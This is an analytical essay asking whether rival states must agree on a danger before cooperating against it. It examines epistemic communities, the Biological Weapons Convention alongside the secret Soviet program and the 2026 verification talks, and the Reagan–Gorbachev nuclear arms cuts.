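# Do rivals need to agree on a danger before they cooperate against it?

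## The claim that rivals must first agree on the danger

States that distrust one another sometimes cooperate against a danger that threatens them all. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the nuclear weapons they had aimed at each other, and in 1972 both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Almost every government has since joined treaties on the ozone layer and on climate change. A common explanation of such agreements is that the parties first came to see the danger in the same way. This explanation leads easily to the precondition claim, which is that rivals will not cooperate against a danger until they share an assessment of it. People who make this claim usually expect scientists to supply the assessment.

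If rivals must first agree on the danger, diplomats should bring experts together before pursuing a treaty, since an early treaty would be wasted effort. If they don't need to agree, governments that wait for agreement may lose years in which they could have cooperated for other reasons.

### The argument behind the claim

The reasoning has four steps.

1. Some dangers are technical, and leaders cannot judge for themselves how grave they are or what would reduce them.
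2. Leaders in that position turn to experts.
3. Experts in rival countries, who work from similar evidence by similar standards, arrive at the same view.
4. Once each government has adopted that view, the two want compatible things, and agreement becomes possible.

These four steps describe one way to reach an agreement, but they don't show that it is the only way, which the precondition claim requires.

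Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, explained how each step works, starting with uncertainty. Citing the social theorist Jon Elster, he argued that leaders can usually list what might happen but cannot put probabilities on it. They want experts to explain physical or social processes, including what causes what and what would probably follow from acting or doing nothing. He expressly excluded guesses about other states' intentions from this expert advice. That exclusion matters more between rivals than between allies. Much of a Soviet leader's fear of American missiles was about what the Americans meant to do with them, and he could not have learned that from an agreed physics of nuclear explosions.

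Haas thought leaders often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock breaks their habits. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to anyone who can offer credible technical advice, while writers on politics expect them to defer only when the advice serves goals they already have. Haas allowed for both possibilities. A leader may consult experts to justify a policy already chosen, to have someone to blame if it fails, or to defend a decision to wait and watch. But experts consulted for these reasons sometimes end up steering policy in a direction the leader had not planned.

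Agreement among the experts is the least secure step. When the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter, and a shared faith in the scientific method does not guarantee that scientists will stand together. A group of experts may also exist in only one country. Its ideas can spread abroad through conferences, journals and joint research, but only if the rival lets its scientists travel, publish and speak. Haas also distinguished consensus from truth. Experts on both sides can agree on a mistake, and he was interested in the political influence of their view, whether or not it was correct.

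A shared view of a problem can lead states away from cooperation. Haas gave the example of international schemes to manage commodity trade. New knowledge produced a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. He concluded that whether expert influence leads to cooperation depends on whether the experts' causal beliefs show a need for it.

### What Haas claimed, and who claims more

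Haas calls a group with this kind of influence an epistemic community, which he defines as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in it. Its members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they have four things in common. They share principled beliefs, which are values that give them a reason to act. They share causal beliefs about which practices produce the problem and how a given policy would change it. They share notions of validity, so they weigh evidence by the same tests. They also share a policy enterprise, which is a set of practices for applying their competence to a set of problems, in the conviction that this will make people better off.

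The combination is demanding. Economists as a whole are a profession in Haas's scheme, while Keynesians who work together for particular policies could form an epistemic community. An interest group may also have values and a policy programme but, unlike its members, those of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. In the dispute over whaling, this willingness to withdraw distinguished the whale biologists from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental lobby. A scientific consensus is therefore not enough to make an epistemic community, because researchers can agree on a finding without agreeing on what anyone should do about it.

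Haas did not claim that states need an epistemic community to cooperate. He called such communities "one possible provider" of advice, and he wrote that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far the experts' preferences shape policy. He also wrote that their influence lasts because members obtain posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. If they fail to get such posts, even a sound consensus may have little effect.

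He did, however, claim that before states can decide whether and how to deal with a problem together, they "must reach some consensus about the nature and scope of the problem" and about how it relates to their other concerns. This is a mild form of the precondition claim. The consensus among governments may come from any source, and he did not specify how much of it they need. He offered little separate argument for the claim.

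Other writers give the idea more weight. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, writes that cooperation on climate change requires states to coordinate on a shared understanding of the physical and social processes involved, as well as on policies. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) call expert consensus a "critical component" of cooperation on new technologies. For AI, the UN's scientific panel is meant to be the basis of that consensus. They do not say that states cannot cooperate without it. None of these writers defends the strongest version of the claim, that scientists must agree before governments can. That version appears mainly in the order of the process, in which a panel is set up, it issues a report, and negotiations start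 from the report.

### Four meanings of "agreeing on the danger"

People who say that two powers agree on a danger may mean that scientists have reached a consensus, that each government accepts it, that each government knows the other accepts it, or that the governments agree on what to do. Each of the first three can be true without the next.

Governments can interpret the same scientific consensus differently. Haas noted many cases in which states reacted differently to the same expert evidence, as the United States and Britain did over the cancer risk from the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. Governments may also bargain over what the consensus is. Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments have the final say on the summary for policymakers. As Hai relates, when governments negotiated the summary on cutting emissions in the panel's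 latest full assessment, China proposed softer wording in place of a phase-out of fossil fuels, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed. Fossil fuel producers got their way. What a government "accepts" after such negotiations is partly a position it has negotiated, so acceptance can result from bargaining as well as lead to it.

Two rival governments may both accept that something is dangerous without knowing that the other does. If both have privately concluded that a certain weapon is too dangerous to use, but each believes that the other still sees an advantage in it, each has a reason to go on building. Leaders can also make the opposite error. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Haas observed that leaders who send a signal tend to presume that the receiver sees the world as they do, and so may assume an agreement that does not exist. Two rivals have a shared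 threat assessment only when both accept the same account of the danger and each knows that the other does. Scientists can help with the account, but each government has to learn what the other believes in some other way, for instance from its budgets, its deployments, or inspections.

Governments that agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. They can quarrel over who should bear the burden of reducing the danger, and each may hope to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, which economists call free riding. Hai adds that governments can agree on a reading of the science because that reading is weak. For example, large polluters who share an interest in doing little may agree to stress uncertainty, and then conclude a weak agreement or none. Governments also sometimes settle on a remedy while disagreeing about why they want it.

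### Signed, kept and deep agreements

"Cooperation" is as loose a word as "agreement". A government may sign a treaty and break it, or keep one that required nothing of it. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, complained that analysts mostly treat cooperation as a yes-or-no matter, and so overlook how much each party gains and what gains the parties leave unrealised.

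The most useful tool for grading cooperation is the depth of a treaty, which comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Depth is the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that threats of punishment have little to do with it. They accepted this finding but pointed out that states choose which treaties to make. A school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply without threats of punishment because they have chosen treaties that require little change. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating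 it from the situation at signing or the trend before it, though they conceded that both estimates are crude.

Several famous agreements required little of their parties. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based launchers at about the level the two sides had or were already building, and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its parties cheated. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by a fifth. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against pollution of that sea, is the most relevant example for the precondition claim, because agreement among experts helped to produce the treaty but the treaty was shallow. Admirers held it up as a success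 of an epistemic community, a network of experts with a shared understanding of a problem. Downs and colleagues judged that the parties reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

Deep cooperation is hard to achieve even when nobody disputes the facts. In a prisoners' dilemma each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Downs and colleagues modelled a tariff agreement of this kind between two states that would otherwise each charge 100 percent. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The two governments in the model agree about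 what tariffs do. That shared assessment brings them to negotiate, but how deep a cut they can sustain depends on their ability to punish each other. The exact limits depend on the numbers chosen for the example, though the general pattern holds wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit.

The claim therefore has three versions to test. The strongest is that rivals who don't share an assessment of the danger will sign nothing. A more cautious version is that they may sign but will cheat, and the most cautious is that they will sign and keep agreements, but only shallow ones. A treaty that rivals signed without a common view of the danger, and that one of them then secretly broke, refutes only the first version.

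### What kind of case would refute the claim

If a shared assessment of the danger is a necessary condition for cooperation, rivals never cooperate without one, so a single case of real cooperation between rivals who did not share an assessment refutes the claim. If it is a sufficient condition, it always leads to cooperation, and a single case of a shared assessment without cooperation refutes the claim. A shared assessment could also be a contributing condition, which makes cooperation likelier or deeper without being necessary or sufficient. No single case can refute that claim, so testing it requires comparing how often rivals cooperate with and without a shared assessment.

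The relevant cases can be provisionally sorted into four groups. They include the nuclear arms cuts that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev set in motion in the 1980s and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone.

| | Strong cooperation | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment shared** | ABM Treaty (1972); Montreal Protocol (1987) | Climate change; Mediterranean Plan |
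| **Assessment not shared** | Reagan–Gorbachev arms cuts; Biological Weapons Convention, as signed | Biological Weapons Convention, as the Soviet Union kept it; United States and China on advanced AI, so far |

Cases at the lower left are evidence against the claim that a shared assessment is necessary, and cases at the upper right are evidence against the claim that it is sufficient. Cases in the other two boxes are compatible with both claims but prove neither. The Biological Weapons Convention appears twice because the Soviet Union signed it and went on developing germ weapons. Other entries could belong in different boxes. Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow, since most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it. They were also unsure how to measure the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War. Those cuts look deep compared with the Soviet Union's record,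 but the Soviet Union no longer existed when they wrote.

A defender of the precondition claim can challenge the lower left box by arguing that the rivals did share an assessment. Whether this works depends on how much agreement counts as a shared assessment. If it is enough that both governments disliked the danger, almost any treaty will confirm the claim, because a government that saw no danger would have had little reason to sign. The claim is worth testing only if a shared assessment means agreeing on how the harm would come about, how bad it would be, and what makes it more or less likely.

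The upper boxes are also hard to interpret, because a shared assessment and a strong treaty could both result from the same political will. Governments that are ready for an agreement may more readily accept the science that supports one, and governments that fear the cost may find reasons to doubt it. Hai's evidence from the IPCC fits this, since states there pressed for readings of the science that suited their bargaining positions.

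It also matters how often rivals cooperate with and without a shared assessment. Suppose that rivals faced forty dangers and shared an assessment of twenty, and that strong cooperation followed in ten of those twenty cases and in two of the others. The two cases of cooperation without a shared assessment would refute the claim that one is necessary, and the ten cases where rivals agreed but did not cooperate strongly would refute the claim that it is sufficient. But strong cooperation would still be five times as common where rivals agreed on the danger, so a diplomat would be right to want that agreement. Someone who had collected only the two exceptions could not know whether they came from twenty cases or three.

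Both sides of the argument have relied on selected cases. The standard example of expert influence is the ABM Treaty, a limit on missile defences that Adler (1992) traced to the ideas of American arms control specialists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Sceptics pick treaties that experts did not bring about. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that their examples of broken treaties were counterexamples to an unqualified theory, not typical cases. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Reagan–Gorbachev cuts are also counterexamples. They can show that rivals do not always need a shared assessment of the danger, but not how often rivals manage without one. To learn that, a researcher would also have to count the dangers over which rivals disagreed and never opened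 talks, and such cases leave few records.

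## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. President Richard Nixon had recently decided that the United States did not need biological weapons. At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly approved what became the largest program any country has run to make them. The convention is therefore a test of whether rivals who disagree about a danger can sign a treaty against it and then keep it.

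### Washington gives up the weapons

The United States had run an offensive biological weapons program since 1943, and the new Nixon administration reviewed it in 1969. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a memorandum in which Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, extended the study's deadline to 5 October. He sent it to the secretaries of state and defense, the director of the CIA, the president's science adviser and the head of the arms control agency, with a copy to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Scientists were one of several groups that would advise Nixon.

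Scientists contributed mainly through the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who reported to the White House. The committee judged biological weapons slow, unreliable and, because the United States already had nuclear arms, redundant. Biologists can assess speed and reliability, but redundancy depends on a country's other forces and its enemies. A government in a different position could therefore accept everything the committee said about biology and still want the weapons.

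Pentagon officials reached opposite conclusions in two papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, warned that the United States could not easily verify what weapons an enemy had. The next twenty years showed that they were right. But their warning mattered less if the committee was also right, because a country that has no use for a weapon can give it up without knowing whether its enemy has done the same.

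Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. His stated reason, quoted in Suresh's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, was that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Suresh adds that the success of nuclear deterrence and the weapons' impracticality also influenced him. Nixon did not make the decision conditional on Soviet restraint or on Soviet agreement with his advisers. The United States disposed of its agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching.

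### The case made in Moscow

The Soviet program dated from about 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing badly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites a scientist from the program who claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence saw no need for biological weapons now that Soviet nuclear forces were growing, and Nixon's science advisers held a similar view. Officials disagreed about the weapons within each government, as well as between the two.

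Soviet biology was also backward. Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected standard genetics, and had banned teaching it until 1964. When Western laboratories began developing genetic engineering, ambitious Soviet scientists wanted the money to catch up.

One of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advanced rapidly in both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party. In the early 1970s he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected from the program, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. He argued that new methods in biology could solve the problems that had held biological weapons back, and that national defence depended on using them. He modeled the letter on a memorandum that had urged Stalin to build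 nuclear weapons, and he asked for similar long-term state funding.

Ovchinnikov may not have cared much about the weapons. Several former scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that he saw them as a way to gain political power and direct funds to researchers he favoured. In one account, which Zilinskas says may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas also thinks Ovchinnikov told officials that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons, an argument the armed forces would find hard to ignore.

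He needed an ally among the generals and found one in Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the biological program for the General Staff, which planned Soviet forces. Smirnov had to win over the officers who wanted to close the program. Zilinskas infers that he did so by telling them that the Americans had only pretended to end theirs and had moved it to companies and universities. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the Ministry of Defence. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but reported to the military.

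Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision, and the influence of scientists is only one of them. The existing program gave supporters of expansion an institution to work from, and the civilian biotechnology industry provided cover. The armed forces habitually acquired any new technology that appeared in the West. The General Staff thought that advanced biological weapons might change the balance against the United States and China. Soviet leaders also had a good chance of keeping the program secret.

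American advice about redundancy would not have applied in Moscow, because the General Staff was considering what the weapons could do for a country in the Soviet Union's position. In the early 1970s Soviet planners believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. The Soviet Union had also fought border clashes in 1969 with China, whose army could draw on a far larger population, and Zilinskas thinks that using nuclear weapons in a border war would have looked inefficient and politically risky to the planners. American biologists could not have judged the weapons' usefulness for them, whether or not the planners judged it correctly.

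### How far the Soviet account can be trusted

The story of the memorandum is second-hand, since Pasechnik never read it and knew of its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences. The documents remain classified, and the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed came from the civilian side of the program, where nobody had clearance to know about high-level decisions. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate. The current director of his old institute also credited him with persuading the leadership, although he describes the result as work on biosecurity, meaning protection against biological threats.

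The two historians could not establish definitively why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or against whom it meant to use them, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes their 900-page book. The program's existence is far better established than the arguments that led to it. The claim that American and Soviet scientists gave their governments opposite advice therefore rests mainly on what people recalled about one document and the man who is said to have written it.

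Zilinskas is also uncertain about the date. He usually dates the decision to 1969–1971, but elsewhere to about 1972, and the director of Ovchinnikov's institute mentions a first decree in 1973. Soviet leaders approved the expansion before anyone had agreed on a treaty if they decided in 1969 or 1970, and in the year they signed it if they decided in 1972. Either way, they were promising to stop something they were already doing, because the older program had never ended.

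| Year | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Britain proposes a treaty in July; Nixon renounces the weapons in November | The old Soviet program is faltering; earliest date for the decision to expand it |
| 1971 | The Soviet Union accepts a treaty on biological weapons alone | An edict orders the creation of Biopreparat |
| 1972 | Both powers sign the convention | A new directorate of the General Staff takes charge of the program |
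| 1975 | The convention enters into force | The program continues |
| 1979 | Soviet authorities blame tainted meat for deaths in Sverdlovsk | The cause is an accident at a military plant |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the program | The Russian Ministry of Defence keeps its institutes closed |

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain put forward the first draft of the treaty in July 1969. Diplomats discussed it in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which included both superpowers and a group of non-aligned states. The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty and wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed the Soviet proposal with the American secretary of state, William Rogers, in 1969. In March 1971 the Soviet government accepted a treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone.

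Suresh explains the Soviet change as diplomacy by a government that did not intend to comply. Zilinskas offers some support for this. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that Communists had to go along with the capitalists for a while because they needed Western credit, agriculture and technology, and that large military programs would continue meanwhile. A biological treaty suited this policy because it improved relations with the United States and required the Soviet armed forces to give up nothing as long as the program stayed secret.

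Non-aligned states asked for strict verification, meaning checks that each party was keeping the agreement, but neither superpower insisted on it. According to Suresh, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would be spies, and the Americans worried that a hidden Soviet program would escape detection. The convention provides for consultation between the parties and lets a state that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The two powers signed in April 1972, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, after 22 states had ratified it.

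In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, which the wind carried over part of the city and six villages. Soviet authorities said people had died from eating tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but outsiders could not confirm this until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described the program to British and American officials. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in breach of the convention. Russian officials have withdrawn that admission since Vladimir Putin came to power, and now say all the work was defensive.

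### Soviet and American experts did agree in public

A defender of the precondition claim could argue that the two sides shared an assessment before the treaty, because their scientists had written one together. At the UN General Assembly's request, Secretary-General U Thant appointed fourteen experts to report on chemical and biological weapons, and they met three times between January and June 1969. The American member was Ivan Bennett, director of the New York University Medical Center, and the Soviet member was O. A. Reutov, a professor of chemistry at Moscow State University. Experts from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland, all Soviet allies, also took part. The members served in a personal capacity and reached unanimous conclusions, which the United Nations published as *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969).

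In this report, four or five months before Nixon's announcement, Soviet and American scientists agreed about both the effects of the weapons and their military value. They agreed that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use would last, and that the country that used the weapons first would be in as much danger as its victim. They also wrote that the weapons added to international tension "without compensating military advantages", and that eliminating them everywhere would not reduce any nation's security.

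U Thant hoped that governments would base political and legal action on the report, and some tried to. A draft resolution in a United Nations document from later that year cites the experts' conclusions in calling for the removal of these weapons from every arsenal. The panel came first, then its report, then the negotiations, which is the order that people who make the precondition claim recommend. But the Soviet government did not accept the conclusion about military value, whatever its diplomats said.

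The report may have had so little effect in Moscow for several reasons. Reutov was a university chemist, and the General Staff got its advice from others. The biological program was also extremely secret, and Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that only a few people even in the General Staff knew of it. The party had to approve every senior scientific appointment, so it is hard to know whether a Soviet professor who signed such a report was giving his own judgment or one that his government was content to see made public.

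The experts were also judging the weapons of 1969, which they called unpredictable and impossible to defend against with certainty. Both problems depended partly on the state of the science, and if Pasechnik's account is right, Ovchinnikov argued that new methods would change the science. A government could accept the UN report's description of existing weapons and still expect better ones.

Agreement about how terrible a weapon is can even encourage a government to acquire it. The American scientist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book on biological warfare after the Second World War. Zilinskas says these works unintentionally convinced Soviet leaders that such weapons were useful, and some former Soviet scientists called the publications the main reason the program expanded in the 1950s.

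### What signing the treaty was worth

There was a scientific consensus in 1969, at least on paper, but the Soviet and American governments did not assess the threat the same way. Soviet leaders expanded a program that American leaders considered pointless, and many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans thought so.

The American government was partly to blame for Soviet suspicions of the United States. In the late 1960s it ran a covert campaign that misled the Soviet Union into thinking the United States had a hidden biological program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. At briefings, the KGB told Soviet scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing the weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American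 facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth, but they did not necessarily pass it on.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention without agreeing on the danger, which refutes the strongest version of the claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate. A defender of the claim could reply that the Soviet signature was insincere and that an insincere promise is not cooperation. But the defender would then be accepting that rivals can produce a treaty without agreeing on the danger, and disputing only what the treaty is worth.

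The convention achieved little as an exchange between the two rivals, and it was shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues. The United States had renounced biological weapons more than two years before it signed. Without a treaty, its stocks would still have been gone by 1972, and it would presumably have kept to its decision. The Soviet Union would still have run its weapons laboratories, and signing changed only how carefully it hid the program.

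The convention may have had more effect on other countries. It had 188 parties by 2023, and CBW Events (2026), a news service on the treaty talks, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. That is hard to test. If true, it is a reason to sign such treaties even when one of the leading powers intends to cheat, but it is not evidence that the two rivals restrained each other.

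If cooperation means keeping an agreement, the case fits the more cautious version of the claim, that rivals who don't share an assessment may sign but will cheat. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were valuable, and they kept them. But the case supports the claim for only one kind of shared assessment. Soviet leaders would still have been tempted to own the weapons if they had agreed that they were horrifying, or even that their effects were hard to control. Sharing the judgment behind Nixon's decision, that a nuclear power has no use for biological weapons whatever its enemy does, might have removed that temptation.

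### Did the cheating come from missing verification?

A rival explanation is that the Soviet Union cheated because it could do so in secret. Zilinskas includes the prospects for secrecy among his six reasons, and the convention gave no one the right to inspect laboratories. American intelligence could not make up for the lack of inspections. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe what it gathered on the program in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. If inspectors had been able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979, the story about tainted meat might not have lasted for more than a decade. On this view, the convention could have worked even if the two governments disagreed about the weapons, provided each could detect the other's violations.

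The American record makes this explanation look incomplete. The United States signed the same treaty, which had no inspectors, and no evidence has emerged that it kept an offensive program. The two governments' different opinions of the weapons are an obvious reason why only the Soviet Union cheated, though not the only possible one. The United States also had a free press and a Congress that controlled military spending, which would have made a large secret program harder to hide.

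The dates also weaken the verification argument. If Soviet leaders made their decision in 1969 or 1970, they could not have been responding to a treaty that had not yet been written. They may have expected to keep escaping inspection, but their motive predated the treaty. The lack of inspectors better explains why the program lasted two decades than why it grew.

A treaty with inspectors may not have been possible either. The Soviet government regarded inspection as espionage and would probably have refused to sign. The result would then have been no treaty, rather than a treaty that one side broke. Inspectors also might not have reassured Moscow about the Americans, since the health minister's visit in 1972 did little to reassure it. In September 1992, after the Cold War, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that was meant to open its military biological institutes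 to visitors from the two countries, but it never gave them access. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Soviet leaders had a reason to cheat because they judged the weapons valuable, and the lack of verification made cheating less risky. If they had agreed with Nixon's advisers about the weapons' value, the convention could probably have survived without inspectors, at least until new technology changed their minds. With good enough inspection, it might have survived the disagreement. The 1972 treaty was backed by neither a shared view nor inspection. Defenders of the precondition claim can fairly blame the failure on the rivals not working toward a common view, and critics can fairly reply that inspection might have worked instead. This case cannot settle the dispute because nobody tried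 either approach.

### The talks in 2026

The parties have been trying to add verification to the convention for decades. Negotiations in the 1990s produced a protocol that the United States rejected in 2001. A conference of the parties revived the subject in 2022 by setting up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026. Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that, by the secretariat's count, delegates had settled or provisionally settled 93.5 percent of the draft text.

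That figure overstates how close delegates are to inspections. In the section on verification, they have agreed on almost all the items in a list of what future discussions might cover, but not on a system of verification. The current draft would create two permanent mechanisms, one for reviewing science and technology and one for international cooperation and assistance, but no verification system.

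Even this is not certain. The United Nations' *Session Program* lists the group's last session for 7 to 11 December, which leaves five working days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement the whole process could implode. Guthrie expects that after such a failure many governments would not want to commit resources for another four years at the next review conference in 2027. Some delegates are already wondering whether it would be better to work through the Geneva Protocol.

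The science mechanism bears most directly on the claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate against it. The UN experts delivered a single report in 1969, and genetic engineering arrived within a few years. A permanent body could revise its account of the weapons as the science changes, so parties would not be relying on an old consensus. It still could not tell whether a government privately agreed with its account.

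## Reagan, Gorbachev and nuclear arms cuts driven by leaders

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries agreed to let each other's inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Both leaders were drawn to the idea of eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, though few of their advisers took that aim seriously. Scientists in the two countries agreed about some of the technical questions and disagreed about others, so the case helps to separate what leaders believed from what experts had established.

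### Reagan's abolitionism

Reagan took office in 1981 with a reputation for welcoming an arms race. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2017) recalls that Reagan's Defense Department proposed almost 10,000 more warheads for ballistic and cruise missiles, and that some of its officials said publicly that the United States might be able to win a nuclear war.

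Reagan hated nuclear weapons. The historian Paul Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces this to August 1945. That December Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but his studio, Warner Brothers, told him he could not take part. As governor of California he often told aides that nuclear weapons should be abolished. He came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, and that people could prevent it. He thought it morally backward for the United States to base its safety on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack because neither could survive the other's retaliation.

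Lettow gave this account in an admiring lecture at a conservative think tank, but he drew on declassified directives and summit transcripts, and Reagan's diary supports his account. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it had left him greatly depressed. Scientists did little to shape Reagan's views on nuclear weapons. He visited the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1967 and liked the idea of defending against missiles, but did not endorse the system its staff described because it would have stopped incoming missiles with nuclear explosions.

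Historians disagree about whether Reagan changed course in office. Lettow thinks he always expected an arms race to end in disarmament, because the Soviet economy could not keep up and its leaders would have to accept deep cuts. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that he turned from confrontation to dialogue around January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, largely because the crises of the previous autumn had made him fear an accidental war. She has since significantly revised that position, according to the essay *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*. Whichever version is right, Reagan had come to fear nuclear war before he met a Soviet leader who said he feared it too.

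### Opposition from advisers, generals and allies

According to Lettow, George Shultz, the secretary of state, was the only senior figure who sympathised with Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. The others thought it impractical and unwise, and many tried to talk Reagan out of it or thwart it. In January 1986 Shultz told his department's arms control officials that he knew many of them opposed the president's aim, and that the British, French, Dutch and Belgian governments did too.

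Opponents of abolition thought nuclear war as terrible as Reagan did, but they believed nuclear weapons prevented it. The Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe, and NATO relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in late 1986 that giving up just ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional military spending. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, also worried because Britain planned to buy its next generation of nuclear missiles from the United States. She flew to see Reagan in November 1986 and obtained a public assurance that deterrence would continue. Among the main allied leaders, only Helmut Kohl of West Germany did not oppose abolition.

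### From missile defence to the Geneva statement

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced research into a defence that would make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Reagan had a very small group prepare the announcement and excluded the State and Defense Departments because he expected them to get in the way. He thought a working defence would make all nuclear weapons negotiable, and that the United States could then share it with everyone as insurance for a world without them. None of his advisers believed this. Some wanted to trade SDI for Soviet missiles, and others wanted to build it and keep the American missiles as well.

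The American and Soviet governments each saw their own missile defences as protective and the other's as a threat. Soviet leaders thought SDI would make an American attack more likely, because the United States could destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and use the defence to stop the few that survived. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who studied the papers of a Soviet defence official, points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2013) that American intelligence reasoned the same way about Soviet defences.

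Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe, and talks resumed only after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and declared in a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan had used almost the same words in a 1982 radio address.

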